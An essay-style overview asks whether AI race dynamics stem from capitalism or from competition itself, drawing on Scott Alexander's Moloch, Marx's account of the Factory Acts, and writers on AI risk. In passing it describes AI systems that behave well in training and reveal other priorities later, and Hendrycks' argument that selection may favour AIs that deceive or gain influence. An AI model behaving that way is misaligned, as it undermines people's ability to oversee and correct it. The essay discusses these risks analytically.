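# Moloch, capitalism and AI risk: is the market economy the problem, or competition itself?

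## What a multipolar trap is, and how competition differs from capitalism

In a multipolar trap, each of several rivals gains by giving up something they all value, so they all give it up and end up worse off than if none had. When rivals match each other's sacrifices one step at a time, the process is called a race to the bottom. Economists study closely related problems, the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons. People writing about artificial intelligence (AI) often call the trap Moloch, a name the blogger Scott Alexander took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Writers on AI risk use the idea to explain why companies and governments might build systems that they themselves think are dangerous.

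Many examples of the trap look like ordinary complaints about capitalism, such as a firm cutting wages or polluting a river because its competitor will do so anyway. People have therefore long disagreed about whether the profit-driven market economy causes reckless AI development, or whether markets are only one of the settings in which competitors get trapped. The answer matters for policy, because public ownership of AI companies might help a great deal if profit drives the danger, but hardly at all if states would race just as hard.

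### A thousand fish farms

Alexander (2017), in *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, imagines a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company and earning $1,000 a month before pollution damage. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, each loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm installs one, each earns $700 a month.

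Now a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999. Everyone else drops to $699, and they notice that Steve is earning more.

Suppose that *m* of the other farms have no filter. A farm that filters earns 700 − *m* dollars, and a farm that does not earns 1,000 − (*m* + 1), or 999 − *m*. Going without a filter therefore earns $299 more whatever *m* is, so a farmer who cares only about his own income will do so regardless of what the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

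| Farms without a filter | Each unfiltered farm earns | Each filtered farm earns | Whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 999 | $1 | −$299 | $700 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

Alexander stops the story at 400 polluters, when Steve, who started it all, earns less than he did when everyone filtered. Polluters break even at 300. Until then, they earn more than they would if everyone filtered, so they have little reason to want to go back.

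The pressure to stop filtering also changes in kind as more farms pollute. A farmer who keeps his filter on when only one or two others pollute still earns almost $700 a month, so he is only passing up extra money. Once 700 farms have switched off their filters, the farms that still filter earn nothing, and the last holdout loses $299 a month until he closes. The nine-hundredth farmer to switch off therefore has a much stronger case than Steve for saying he had no choice.

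When Steve switches off his filter, he gains $299 and costs the other 999 farms $1 each. That $999 is an externality, a cost of one actor's choice that falls on others. Externalities can arise without rivals. In Alexander's example, a man sells his house to an incompetent wasp farmer. Both are content with the sale, but the neighbours get stung. The lake is a trap because every farm imposes an externality on every other farm.

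The way out is coordination, which requires both an agreement among rivals and a means of enforcing it. Agreement alone fails on the lake. Steve persuades everyone except a farmer called Mike to sign a Filter Pact. Mike then earns $999 a month while everyone else earns $699, and the pact unravels. Dividing the lake into private plots also fails, because waste drifts across property lines. Alexander's remedy is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who does not filter.

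Alexander wrote that he knew of no loophole-free protection against externalities besides government and things that work just like it. The economist David Friedman answered that the sentence stays true if one deletes everything from "besides" onwards. *David Friedman's Answers to the Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2016), a blog post that collects some of his replies, argues that individually rational choices can add up to a bad result for the group under a government as well as in a market, because the king has incentives of his own. This seems right, and if so, Alexander's remedy works only where the enforcer wants, or can be made to want, clean water. The argument doesn't settle what happens when the rivals are themselves kings, with nobody above them.

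### Misalignment, and what a race does to it

In the AI version of the story, safety work is the filter, and the chance of building something nobody can control is the waste. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system is driven to achieve and what the people affected by it value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes it from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm. Developers train an AI system against some measure of success, and the system may find ways to score well that defeat the measure's purpose. Worse, it may behave well during training and show other priorities later, when it is capable of acting on them. None of this requires malice. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, repeats Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who bears ants no grudge but drowns them by building a hydroelectric dam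 that floods their anthill. Lovely also cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI could lead to human extinction or something comparably permanent. The survey measures opinion, and the fear rests more on the argument about misalignment than on the survey.

A race makes this worse because finding out whether a system is misaligned takes time. A developer who spends six months on tests may lose customers, investment or a military advantage to a rival that releases first. Like the farmer who keeps his filter, the careful developer would then be at a disadvantage and would still suffer along with everybody else if the rival's untested system went badly wrong.

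The lake is a simpler case than AI in one respect, because fish farmers know exactly what a missing filter costs. With AI, according to *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay that treats the existential risk from AI as an externality, people disagree about whether the "pollution" is harmful at all, nobody knows when its effects would appear, and most politicians can't understand the mechanism.

Another difference gives AI developers more reason for restraint than Steve has. He bears a thousandth of the harm he does, but a company whose product kills everyone kills its own directors too. A director who was certain of that would not release the product for any share of the market. So the analogy holds only if developers think the danger is small or doubtful, or if they expect a rival to cause the disaster anyway.

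### Rivalry, profit and private ownership

Competition, in the broad sense used here, is any rivalry in which one party's gain in position is another's loss. The parties may be firms, states, scientists or candidates for office. Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold the productive property, most people work for wages, and firms must make a profit in markets to survive.

Competition can exist without capitalism, although the two mostly occur together in a modern market economy and people often treat them as one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) lists features that many scholars use to define the system, including private ownership, wage labour, market exchange and production for profit, and notes that each of these individually existed long before anything historians would call capitalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's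 *Socialism* describes proposals for "market socialism", in which most productive property is under democratic control and extensive markets remain. Such an economy could have no capitalist class and still have plenty of competition. If a thousand workers' cooperatives shared Alexander's lake and the members of each looked only to their own income, each cooperative would still gain $299 by switching off its filter.

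It helps to keep the lake and change who runs it.

Suppose one company buys all thousand farms. The profit motive is as strong as before, but the company now bears all of the damage. It earns $700,000 a month if it runs every filter and nothing if it runs none, so it runs them all and the trap disappears. Now suppose the waste instead flows out of the lake and poisons a village downstream, while the fish stay healthy. The company then has a reason to pollute even without competitors, because running no filters saves it $300,000 a month.

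Suppose instead that a ministry owns the farms and promotes the managers whose farms show the best monthly results. Nobody earns a private profit, but each manager still does better than his colleagues by switching off his filter, so the lake becomes polluted, as it did under private owners.

In the final case, one planner runs the whole lake, with no rivals or shareholders. Nothing in this arrangement rewards pollution, but the planner may still pollute the lake through ignorance or because he cares little about the villagers downstream.

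These cases give a grid for sorting evidence about AI.

| | Rivals | No rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Private profit** | Firms in a market | A monopoly |
| **No private profit** | States in an arms race; scientists racing for priority | A single planner |

Grey and Segerie aim to catalogue risks and take no side on capitalism, but they make a similar distinction in their list of "risk amplifiers", the conditions that make every AI danger more likely and more severe. They list race dynamics, which push developers to deploy before adequate testing, separately from corporate indifference, where a company accepts a known risk for profit. Either can occur without the other, since a monopoly could be indifferent to risk and two governments could race. Another entry covers failure to act together even when everyone agrees on the problem.

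Real cases don't fit the grid neatly. Monopolies can still face competition from firms that might enter their market, and a state laboratory can have private contractors. The bottom row also shows less about socialism than it may appear to. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of socialism classes a state that controls the economy without itself being under democratic control as statism, so we can learn about life without private profit from such a state's record, but rather little about democratic socialism. Marx's view raises a problem for the top row. He thought the profit motive and rivalry were inseparable in practice, because competition forces individual capitalists to accumulate. If he was right, a capitalism without rivals may be more of a thought experiment than something we could observe.

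### Three explanations of the danger

The capitalism thesis is that the profit-driven market economy is the main cause of reckless AI development. The competition thesis is that the main cause, under any economic system, is rivalry without enforceable agreement. Both sides can agree that today's AI companies are capitalist firms in fierce competition, so describing those firms in more detail will not show which thesis is right. The two theses differ over whether AI development would still be reckless if either the market economy or the rivalry were removed and the other remained.

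If private profit were removed but the rivals remained, for example as state laboratories in countries that distrust each other, the capitalism thesis predicts that most of the danger would go away, while the competition thesis predicts that most of it would remain. If instead a single profit-seeking company developed all advanced AI with no competitors, the capitalism thesis predicts that it would still skimp on safety wherever the harm falls on outsiders, as the owner of the lake did with the village. The competition thesis predicts that the company would mostly slow down and test. Each thesis is a claim about the *main* cause, so a mixed result is quite possible, with profit speeding up a race that would exist without it.

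*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), published on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, comes close to the thesis that capitalism is the problem. It repeats the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism", and it attributes the constant retraining of ever larger models to corporate decisions under market incentives rather than technical necessity. Its best counter-example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built without seeking private profit, using public computers, licensed data and hydropower. Apertus shows that people can build AI for reasons other than money, but it is weaker evidence of what a public laboratory would do in a close race with a hostile one.

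The same essay dismisses any pledge to scale back deployment as futile because China has succeeded with open models that its government endorses. This argument rests on rivalry between states, so it would hold even if no American firm had shareholders.

Other writers treat capitalism and competition as the same cause. *Driven to Extinction* argues that armed forces will push AI towards greater autonomy because human decisions are slow, then within a few lines blames "capitalism's competitive structure" for making caution a liability. The argument may be sound, but armies are not companies competing in a market, so the military half of it supports the competition thesis, which the word "capitalism" obscures.

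A third view is that blaming systems excuses individuals too easily, because particular people decide to race and could decide otherwise. Lovely's article lends this view some support. He reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist", and that Sam Altman, months before he co-founded OpenAI, said that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Someone with different beliefs in the same position, facing the same investors and rivals, might have acted differently. To test this view, one would change the people and hold profit and rivalry fixed.

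A defender of either thesis will answer that the position determines who fills it, because if one founder declines, investors find another. The strength of that answer depends partly on the number of competitors, as the lake example illustrates. If the total damage is still $1,000 per farm when nobody filters, but there are only *n* large farms, each unfiltered farm costs every farm 1,000/*n* dollars. Switching off a $300 filter then pays only if 300 is greater than 1,000/*n*, which requires at least four farms. With three, each owner loses about $33 by polluting, whatever the others do, so there is no trap. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so perhaps their leaders have more room to choose than Steve's neighbours did. But the lake has no prize for finishing first, and a large enough prize could bring the temptation back even with only two competitors.

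## Scott Alexander's Moloch and its extension from markets to AI

In the second part of "Howl", written in 1955, Allen Ginsberg asks what ate up people's brains and imagination, and answers Moloch, a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children. His Moloch has running money for blood and ten armies for fingers. *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, counts the name 39 times in that part of the poem and says that Ginsberg got the idea from *Metropolis*, Fritz Lang's silent film in which a factory machine turns into Moloch and swallows its workers. Many commentators take Moloch to stand for capitalism, which isn't surprising given these origins.

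Alexander starts his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) from this reading. He accepts that capitalism is a big part of the meaning but says that "it doesn't quite fit", and he substitutes the word into some of Ginsberg's stranger lines, where it sounds absurd. That is more of a joke than an argument, because a poem can be about capitalism even if the word doesn't fit every line. His real argument for a wider reading is a list of fourteen situations, many of them involving no capitalists, in which everyone follows their own incentives and the result is bad for all of them. He uses the demon's name because picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge of it.

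### Fourteen traps

In the first ten cases, competition is so intense that anyone who holds on to the shared value loses out and eventually disappears. In the last four, competition is weaker. Conditions stay tolerable, but resources go to waste and nobody inside the system can fix the problem.

| | Case | What the rivals want | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | A shorter sentence | The better deal both get by staying silent |
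| 2 | Dollar auction | A one-dollar bill | As much as ten dollars |
| 3 | Fish farms | Income | Clean water |
| 4 | Rats on an island | Food and surviving young | Leisure and art |
| 5 | Capitalism | Survival in the market | Decent wages and conditions |
| 6 | Two-income families | Houses near good schools | Time with their children |
| 7 | Early agriculture | Strength against other tribes | A healthier life as hunter-gatherers |
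| 8 | Arms races | Military security | Money for health and education |
| 9 | Cancer | More copies of the cell | The health of the body |
| 10 | Tax competition | Business and jobs | Revenue and regulation |
| 11 | Education | Jobs that require a degree | Years and money spent on the degree |
| 12 | Science | Striking publications | Reliable statistics |
| 13 | Corporate subsidies | Campaign donations | Roughly $100 billion a year of public money |
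| 14 | Congress | Votes at home | The good of the country |

Alexander treats capitalism much like the rats in his preceding example. A garment maker in a highly competitive industry would like to pay his workers more, but doing so would raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would put him out of business. His rivals may be just as kind, but none of them can raise wages without an ironclad guarantee that the others will do the same.

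Arms races work in the same way. Alexander says that large countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defence. A country that moves too much of that money to schools risks invasion, just as a garment maker that pays too much in wages risks bankruptcy, even though no defence minister has to make a profit. This parallel makes the essay an argument for the competition thesis.

Alexander's list shows that traps can arise without capitalism, since it includes rats, tumours and the first farmers. It doesn't show how much of the trouble in a modern economy comes from competition itself and how much comes from what firms compete for. A critic of capitalism could accept all fourteen examples and still reply that AI companies belong under the fifth, which is capitalism.

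Alexander also treats two mechanisms, choice and selection, as one. Arms races work by choice, because a government sees its neighbour's missiles and decides to buy its own. Selection works on the rats without any decision. Some rats spend less time on art, more of their young survive, and after a few generations no rat makes art. Garment makers face both mechanisms. An owner may cut wages because he has seen what his rivals charge, or he may refuse, go bankrupt and leave the trade to owners who cut theirs. Selection is harder to stop by persuasion, because it keeps removing the people who were persuaded.

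One example, which Alexander borrows in outline from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and puts before the list, involves no rivalry. In an imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anybody who breaks this rule or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the arrangement and nobody gains any advantage from it. They are trapped by a well-enforced rule, which Alexander elsewhere offers as the cure. So a result that everybody hates need not come from competition, and enforcement can preserve a terrible rule as firmly as a good one.

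### What has held the traps back

If traps are so common, it is puzzling that life isn't a great deal worse. Alexander gives four reasons.

Excess resources are one restraint on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the seabed, the animals that find it eat well until their numbers catch up with the food. Alexander thinks modern humanity has a similar surplus, so people can make art and be kind without losing everything to rivals who don't. Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep soon gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants as many children as possible is still limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes.

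Alexander says coordination can also help. Governments enforce agreements with laws and police, and students do much the same when they shun cheats. He doesn't treat coordination as a cure-all, because the institutions that enforce it are made up of people who compete for jobs and votes, so they have traps of their own.

The remaining restraint, and the one that matters most for AI, is that rivals in markets and democracies win partly by giving people what they want. Alexander's example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans. Its owner is in a life-and-death struggle with other plantations and would sacrifice almost anything for an edge. But the owner still has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept, so the competition benefits both groups up to a point.

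Alexander then breaks the connection one piece at a time. Suppose the owner discovers a toxic pesticide that raises his yield but makes his customers ill, and neither they nor the government know about it. Americans can still refuse to buy his coffee, but they don't know they have a reason to. Suppose next that a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job. The owner still needs pickers, but he can replace any one of them, so he can cut wages to the limit of what workers can physically endure. Then someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than a person can. The owner no longer needs pickers at all, so any pressure to treat them well is gone. He never had a reason to protect some other interests, such as those of a rare bird whose habitat the plantation occupies or a tribe whose ancestors are buried under it.

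Throughout the story, profit still depends on satisfying somebody's wants, but those of fewer and fewer people. The robot does the most lasting damage, because a machine that does the job more cheaply will usually stay, whereas newspapers can expose a pesticide and a labour glut can pass.

Competition explains less of this example than Alexander suggests. A single owner of all the coffee land in the world would still gain from a pesticide that nobody knows about, and from a robot that costs less than a picker. But under competition, an owner with scruples can't afford to act on them. The example therefore supports the capitalism thesis about why the temptation exists, and the competition thesis about why decent people give in to it.

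He finds the same weakness in elections, where candidates compete for votes rather than profit. Very long prison terms may be unfair and expensive, but a politician who shortens them takes the blame for the first released prisoner who kills someone. Whenever good policy conflicts with winning votes, politicians who want to keep their seats must put votes first.

### Why technology would loosen every restraint

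A trap can form only when competitors can trade something valuable for an advantage, and new technology keeps creating opportunities to do so. A nuclear arms race, for example, was impossible before nuclear weapons existed. Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints.

Physical limits are the easiest to remove. Drugs could keep a slave awake and calm, satellite tracking could stop him from running away, and a robot needs neither food nor sleep. Excess resources depend on population growing slowly. A child takes nine months of pregnancy and about eighteen years to raise, but anyone with spare hardware could copy a digital mind at once. If some minds copy themselves freely and others hold back, the copiers fill the available hardware and everyone ends up at subsistence.

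The coffee robot example shows how the need to please customers weakens. Alexander imagines machines overtaking workers with an IQ of 80, then 120, then 180. At each stage, another group loses its value as workers and, without wages, as customers. A few robot owners may do well. People can still vote, but better propaganda lets politicians win votes without governing well.

His case against coordination is less convincing. He admits that the internet helps people to organise, but says that untraceable ways of selling things may put some dangerous trades beyond the reach of any enforcer, and that coordination works only while the coordinators hold more than half of the force. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than all of humanity, would hold more than half by definition. People would then be unable to force it to keep an agreement, but that has little bearing on agreements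 among the people deciding whether to build one. Technology may even help them. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), the former poker champion Liv Boeree and her host Spencer Greenberg discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Inspectors might use related methods to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects to the pessimism more generally, because Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour.

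If nothing stops the slide, Alexander expects one of two endings. The first, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that people build a superintelligence with a worthless goal, classically making paperclips, and it uses up everything else to achieve it. The second, from the economist Robin Hanson, is that software copies of human minds compete endlessly and edit themselves to compete better, until they have dropped art, love and possibly, as Bostrom suggests, consciousness.

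Only Hanson's ending is a multipolar trap. The paperclip maker has no rivals left, and its goal would be just as worthless if its builders had taken their time and still failed to give it a better one. The problem there is misalignment, which a race makes more likely but a lone, careless inventor could also cause.

### The Gardener

Alexander writes that the opposite of a trap is a garden, where a single gardener decides what grows. The blogger Warg Franklin had proposed a small one, a planned society that would bring capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas under human control. Alexander admires the proposal but rejects small gardens because outsiders wouldn't cooperate. A society that bans strong AI and biological weapons still faces foreigners who don't, so it must join their race, lose to them, or spend more and more on its defenses.

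So the Gardener has to rule everywhere, and the only candidate Alexander sees is a superintelligence that shares human values. He hopes that once machines can design better machines, they will improve so fast that one system gets far ahead of everything else and can permanently suppress competition.

This adds the prize that the fish farmers didn't have. Imagine two laboratories whose leaders care nothing for money and want only a benevolent Gardener, but trust themselves more than each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each thinks its own superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if it works carefully and 70 percent if it hurries, but thinks its rival's has only a 30 percent chance if the rival is careful and 20 percent if it hurries. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it finishes first 80 percent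 of the time. A laboratory that hurries while its rival is careful therefore expects a 62 percent chance of a good outcome (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30). The other cases work out as follows.

| Chance of a good outcome, by our own estimate | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **We are careful** | 55% | 32% |
| **We hurry** | 62% | 45% |

Hurrying looks better whatever the rival does, so both laboratories hurry. Each then expects a 45 percent chance of success, when it could have had 55 percent if both had been careful. This is a multipolar trap even though neither laboratory is greedy. If each trusted the other as much as itself, care would be the better choice in both columns (80 against 72 percent, and 72 against 70) and the trap would disappear. Belief in the Gardener is therefore a reason to race only for those who fear that somebody worse will win the race.

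Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which works on public understanding of catastrophic risks, described this reasoning on the podcast The Great Simplification in May 2023. He said each developer thinks of himself as "the ethical guy" who will win and then use the power for good. His examples were OpenAI, which began as a non-profit worried about DeepMind's lead, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to work on safety. In his account, both ended up in the race they had worried about.

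Alexander's remedy also relies on the claim that a monarch is an "unincentivized incentivizer", someone who has permanently won every competition and so can look at the whole system from outside. No actual king fits this description. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that every ruler stays in power by keeping some group of essential supporters happy, and that autocrats differ from democrats mainly in how few supporters they need. A king who neglects his generals may soon face a rival. Alexander does acknowledge a different problem, that a monarch free of all incentives would leave everyone subject to one man's whims. He calls the choice between tyranny and traps a really hard problem and doesn't resolve it.

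A superintelligence might escape the objection about generals, because it might not need any. But the coffee example shows why that is worrying. The owner treated his pickers tolerably because he needed them, and once he had the robot, he no longer did. A Gardener that needs nobody's cooperation would be free of competition, but also of any pressure to look after people. How it treated them would depend on whether its builders had given it the right values, possibly at the first attempt and in a hurry.

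### Nick Land on the same process

Alexander assumes that an outcome without human values is a disaster. The British philosopher Nick Land describes much the same process and doesn't want anyone to stop it. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on his work, traces how he came to see capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity, and portrays him as ecstatic about its separation from human concerns. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land compares the modern situation to a brake failure. He argues that societies are losing the ability to decide anything in time, so a public debate about acceleration has probably started too late to matter. Blaze Media quotes him as writing in 2017 that there is no distinction "between the destruction of capitalism and its intensification".

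Land is perhaps better described as refusing to judge this process by what it does for humans than as welcoming it. In Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land answers "Totally" when the interviewer says that people often ask him whether he is *for* acceleration, and that he dismisses the question as beside the point for a critical philosopher.

Alexander has no such doubts about where Land stands, and thinks Land went wrong by overlooking the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis is right, whatever wins the competition could be extremely intelligent and still contain nothing of value. The two men disagree far more about what is valuable than about how the process works. On how it works, Land is closer to the capitalism thesis because he identifies the process with capital itself, while Alexander treats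 capitalism as one of fourteen examples.

### Later writers on markets and AI

Boeree says Alexander's essay inspired her to start making videos about Moloch. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, interviewed her for *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI*. A month later, Tegmark himself talked about Moloch on Lex Fridman's podcast.

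A reader's comment under Madhav's *Summary* of that interview highlights Tegmark's line "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". Nobody who was sure of that would want to win, so the race can continue only while some competitors think it is an arms race. Tegmark's argument is a version of the competition thesis, and it applies to governments as much as to firms. In a blog post about people who fear advanced AI, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) accuses Tegmark of avoiding the subject of capitalism, though Tegmark does bring it up in the interview.

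Boeree mostly supports the competition thesis too. On Clearer Thinking she prefers to define Moloch by rivalry among many agents, and mentions the view that a one-party dictatorship may be the result of an earlier, ruthless competition. In her telling, DeepMind had no serious rival in pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly any intellectual task) until OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined, and each new entrant gave companies more reason to spend on progress and less reason to spend on safety. She does not object to competition itself. Rival teams at CERN raced to confirm the Higgs boson, and this benefited science because the way to win was to do what everyone wanted done.

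Boeree says "I love capitalism", but finds "a fatal flaw" in how it reduces everything to money, so that whatever money doesn't measure suffers. This flaw doesn't depend on the number of competitors, since a monopoly that considered only profit would have it too. Boeree therefore accepts part of the argument that capitalism is the problem, although she wants to make firms account for the damage they do rather than replace them. She also sees more room for individuals to act than Alexander does. She publicly opposed beauty filters on social media, expecting it to hurt her, but gained followers. She thinks the trap she had described was real, but that some traps are easier to escape than others.

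Schmachtenberger comes closer to blaming capitalism. *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, his filmed conversation with Boeree, has a chapter on capitalism and is introduced as an account of the game theory and exponential growth beneath the modern economic system. On The Great Simplification, he compares Moloch with Adam Smith's invisible hand. Both are names for the combined result of millions of separate choices, a result that nobody chose. He says Smith's version is benevolent provided that people want only things that improve their lives and choose rationally among them. He also hints that the market is already something like a general artificial intelligence that uses people to pursue its goal.

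Yet the history he tells begins long before capitalism. In his example, one people believes in the spirit of the buffalo and so refuses to castrate a buffalo and whip it in front of a plough. Another people does plough with buffalo, and gets more food, a larger population and better odds in a bad winter. When the two come into conflict, the ploughing people wins, and from then on everyone has to use the plough. He says AI will serve the aims of whoever builds it, which means profit for a public corporation but national security for an army. The way out of a trap is agreement, which a state can enforce within its borders but nobody can enforce between states. This is very nearly the competition thesis, since it treats capitalism as the most powerful current form of a much older contest.

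Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside make the argument without the mythology in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They name an AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational failures and AI systems that escape control. The race includes both armies and companies, because both face pressure to deploy unsafe systems and hand decisions over to them. Among other remedies, they suggest public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a single project shared by several nations. Such a project would remove both private profit and rivalry, so even if it worked, we wouldn't know which had been the problem.

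Hendrycks applies the selection argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that things vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers and armies keep those that perform best. If systems that deceive people or gain influence perform better, they will become more common even if no one wants them to, as in Alexander's story of the rats. The weak point is whether such systems would perform better, because developers choose which traits to keep, as dog breeders do, and can select against deception when they can detect it.

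*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops the lesson of the coffee robot. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people could lose control as AI replaces them in many small steps that each make sense at the time, without the sudden seizure of power that most fears about AI involve. They say economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because people could vote or refuse to buy, and partly because these systems needed human workers, artists, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that does the same work weakens both kinds of influence. Losing influence over one system can also weaken people's influence over another. For instance, companies that no longer need employees can use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to restrain those companies.

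In the paper, competition is mainly the reason holding back is difficult, since a firm or state that insists on keeping humans in their jobs falls behind those that don't. To that extent, the paper supports the competition thesis. But the danger it describes comes from people no longer being needed, and competition only brings that about sooner. A planned economy with no competitors or shareholders could also stop needing its workers, who would then have to rely on the planners' goodwill.

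## The Marxist account of competition, and the charge that Moloch hides capitalism

Karl Marx described the predicament of Alexander's garment maker almost 150 years before Alexander did, and Alexander has written that Marx understood the mechanism "very very well". But in *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx treats the pressure on employers as a feature of capitalism, which began at a particular time and could end. His account is the best-developed version of the capitalism thesis, and it is the basis for the complaint that talk of Moloch hides the real cause of reckless AI development.

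### The potters' petition

Chapter 10 of *Capital* is about the length of the working day. In it, Marx gives two reasons why many employers ruined the health of the workers they depended on, even though they had no long-term interest in doing so.

An individual employer didn't bear the loss when his workers wore out or died young, because he could replace them with the workers who kept arriving from the countryside. Marx compares him to a speculator in a share swindle, who knows a crash is coming but hopes it will ruin his neighbour after he has taken his own money out. The damage to health was an externality, because the workers and their families suffered it rather than the employer.

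The other reason applies even to an employer who cared. Marx writes that the outcome does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", because free competition subjects each of them to "external coercive laws". By this he means the pressure that makes every capitalist cut costs and expand, whether or not he wants to.

His evidence is in a footnote. Early in 1863, 26 firms that owned large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government for a law to limit child labour. They said they deplored the harm it did, but could not prevent it "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". A pottery that sent its children home early would have had higher costs than one that didn't, and no owner could make the others keep a promise.

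Marx later added a case in which manufacturers did agree. When the price of cotton rose, the mill owners of Blackburn jointly shortened their mills' hours for a fixed period, which ended in about November 1871. The richer owners, who had both spinning and weaving mills, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it. Marx doesn't say that anybody broke the agreement, which covered hours and left the rich firms free to compete in other ways.

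The potters may have acted partly out of self-interest. The 26 firms were large, and a limit on child labour might have hurt their smaller competitors more than it hurt them. But a firm that petitions for this reason still wants a law that binds everyone, including itself.

### What the Factory Acts did

A law was not enough without enforcement. According to Marx, Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money for officials to enforce them, so employers ignored the laws. The more serious Factory Act of 1833 banned most work by children under 9 in textile mills, and limited children under 13 to eight hours a day and those under 18 to twelve.

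Owners soon found a way round it. The Act let them start and stop each child's work at any time within a fifteen-hour day, and they used shifts so complicated that no inspector could tell how long any child had worked. Because the law was only partly enforced, the owners who obeyed it were at a disadvantage, and they complained repeatedly to Parliament about unfair competition from those who didn't.

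Later Acts closed some loopholes, but the courts undermined them. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions in seven districts against owners who used the shift system, and the magistrates supported him in only one case. In February 1850, a higher court ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act made its limits meaningless, and many owners who had been afraid to use shifts adopted them. Workers held threatening meetings. Some owners also complained, because the law now applied in one county and not in the next.

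The compromise that Parliament passed that August raised the legal working day for women and young people from 10 to 10½ hours on weekdays. In return, it required them all to work between six in the morning and six in the evening and to take their meals at the same time, which an inspector could check by looking at a clock. This ended the shift system for them, and in 1853 Parliament closed the remaining gap for children.

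The regulated industries then grew quickly until 1860, and their workers' health improved. The potteries came under the Acts in 1864. Many pottery owners, unlike the 26 petitioners, had protested that regulation was technically impossible in their trade. Marx writes in his later chapter on machinery that potters overcame the technical obstacles within sixteen months by adopting better methods of preparing clay and drying their wares.

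This history counts against the capitalism thesis. The Acts stopped a race to the bottom while leaving private ownership, wage labour and the profit motive in place. An enforceable rule seems to have been enough, as the competition thesis predicts.

A Marxist has two good answers. The first is that the pressure to cut costs, which had led owners to impose long hours, survived the law that limited them. Marx describes in the same chapter on machinery how owners who could no longer lengthen the day ran their machines faster and had workers tend more of them. Inspectors who stop one kind of cost-cutting therefore have to watch for others.

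The other answer is that the rule came out of political conflict. Parliament had plenty of manufacturers' friends in it, and for thirty years it had passed laws without enforcing them. In Marx's account, it changed because workers organised and because the ruling groups were quarrelling. Manufacturers wanted the workers' help in abolishing the Corn Laws, the duties that kept grain expensive, so they promised them a ten-hour day. Landowners, whose rents depended on those duties, took revenge by denouncing conditions in the mills. David Friedman's objection to the King of the Lake was that a king has incentives of his own. In England, the workers, who bore the harm but were not among the competing owners, helped change Parliament's incentives.

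### Marx's own Moloch

If Moloch is a name that hides capitalism, Marx is an unlikely person to have used it. He did so several times.

The best-known example is from October 1864, when Marx celebrated the law limiting the working day to ten hours in his *Inaugural Address of the International Working Men's Association*. Economists such as Andrew Ure and Nassau Senior had predicted that any such limit would destroy British industry. Marx replied that, if so, the industry was a vampire that could live only on blood, including children's. He compared it unfavourably with the cult of Moloch, whose worshippers had killed children perhaps once a year and whose god had shown "no exclusive bias for the children of the poor".

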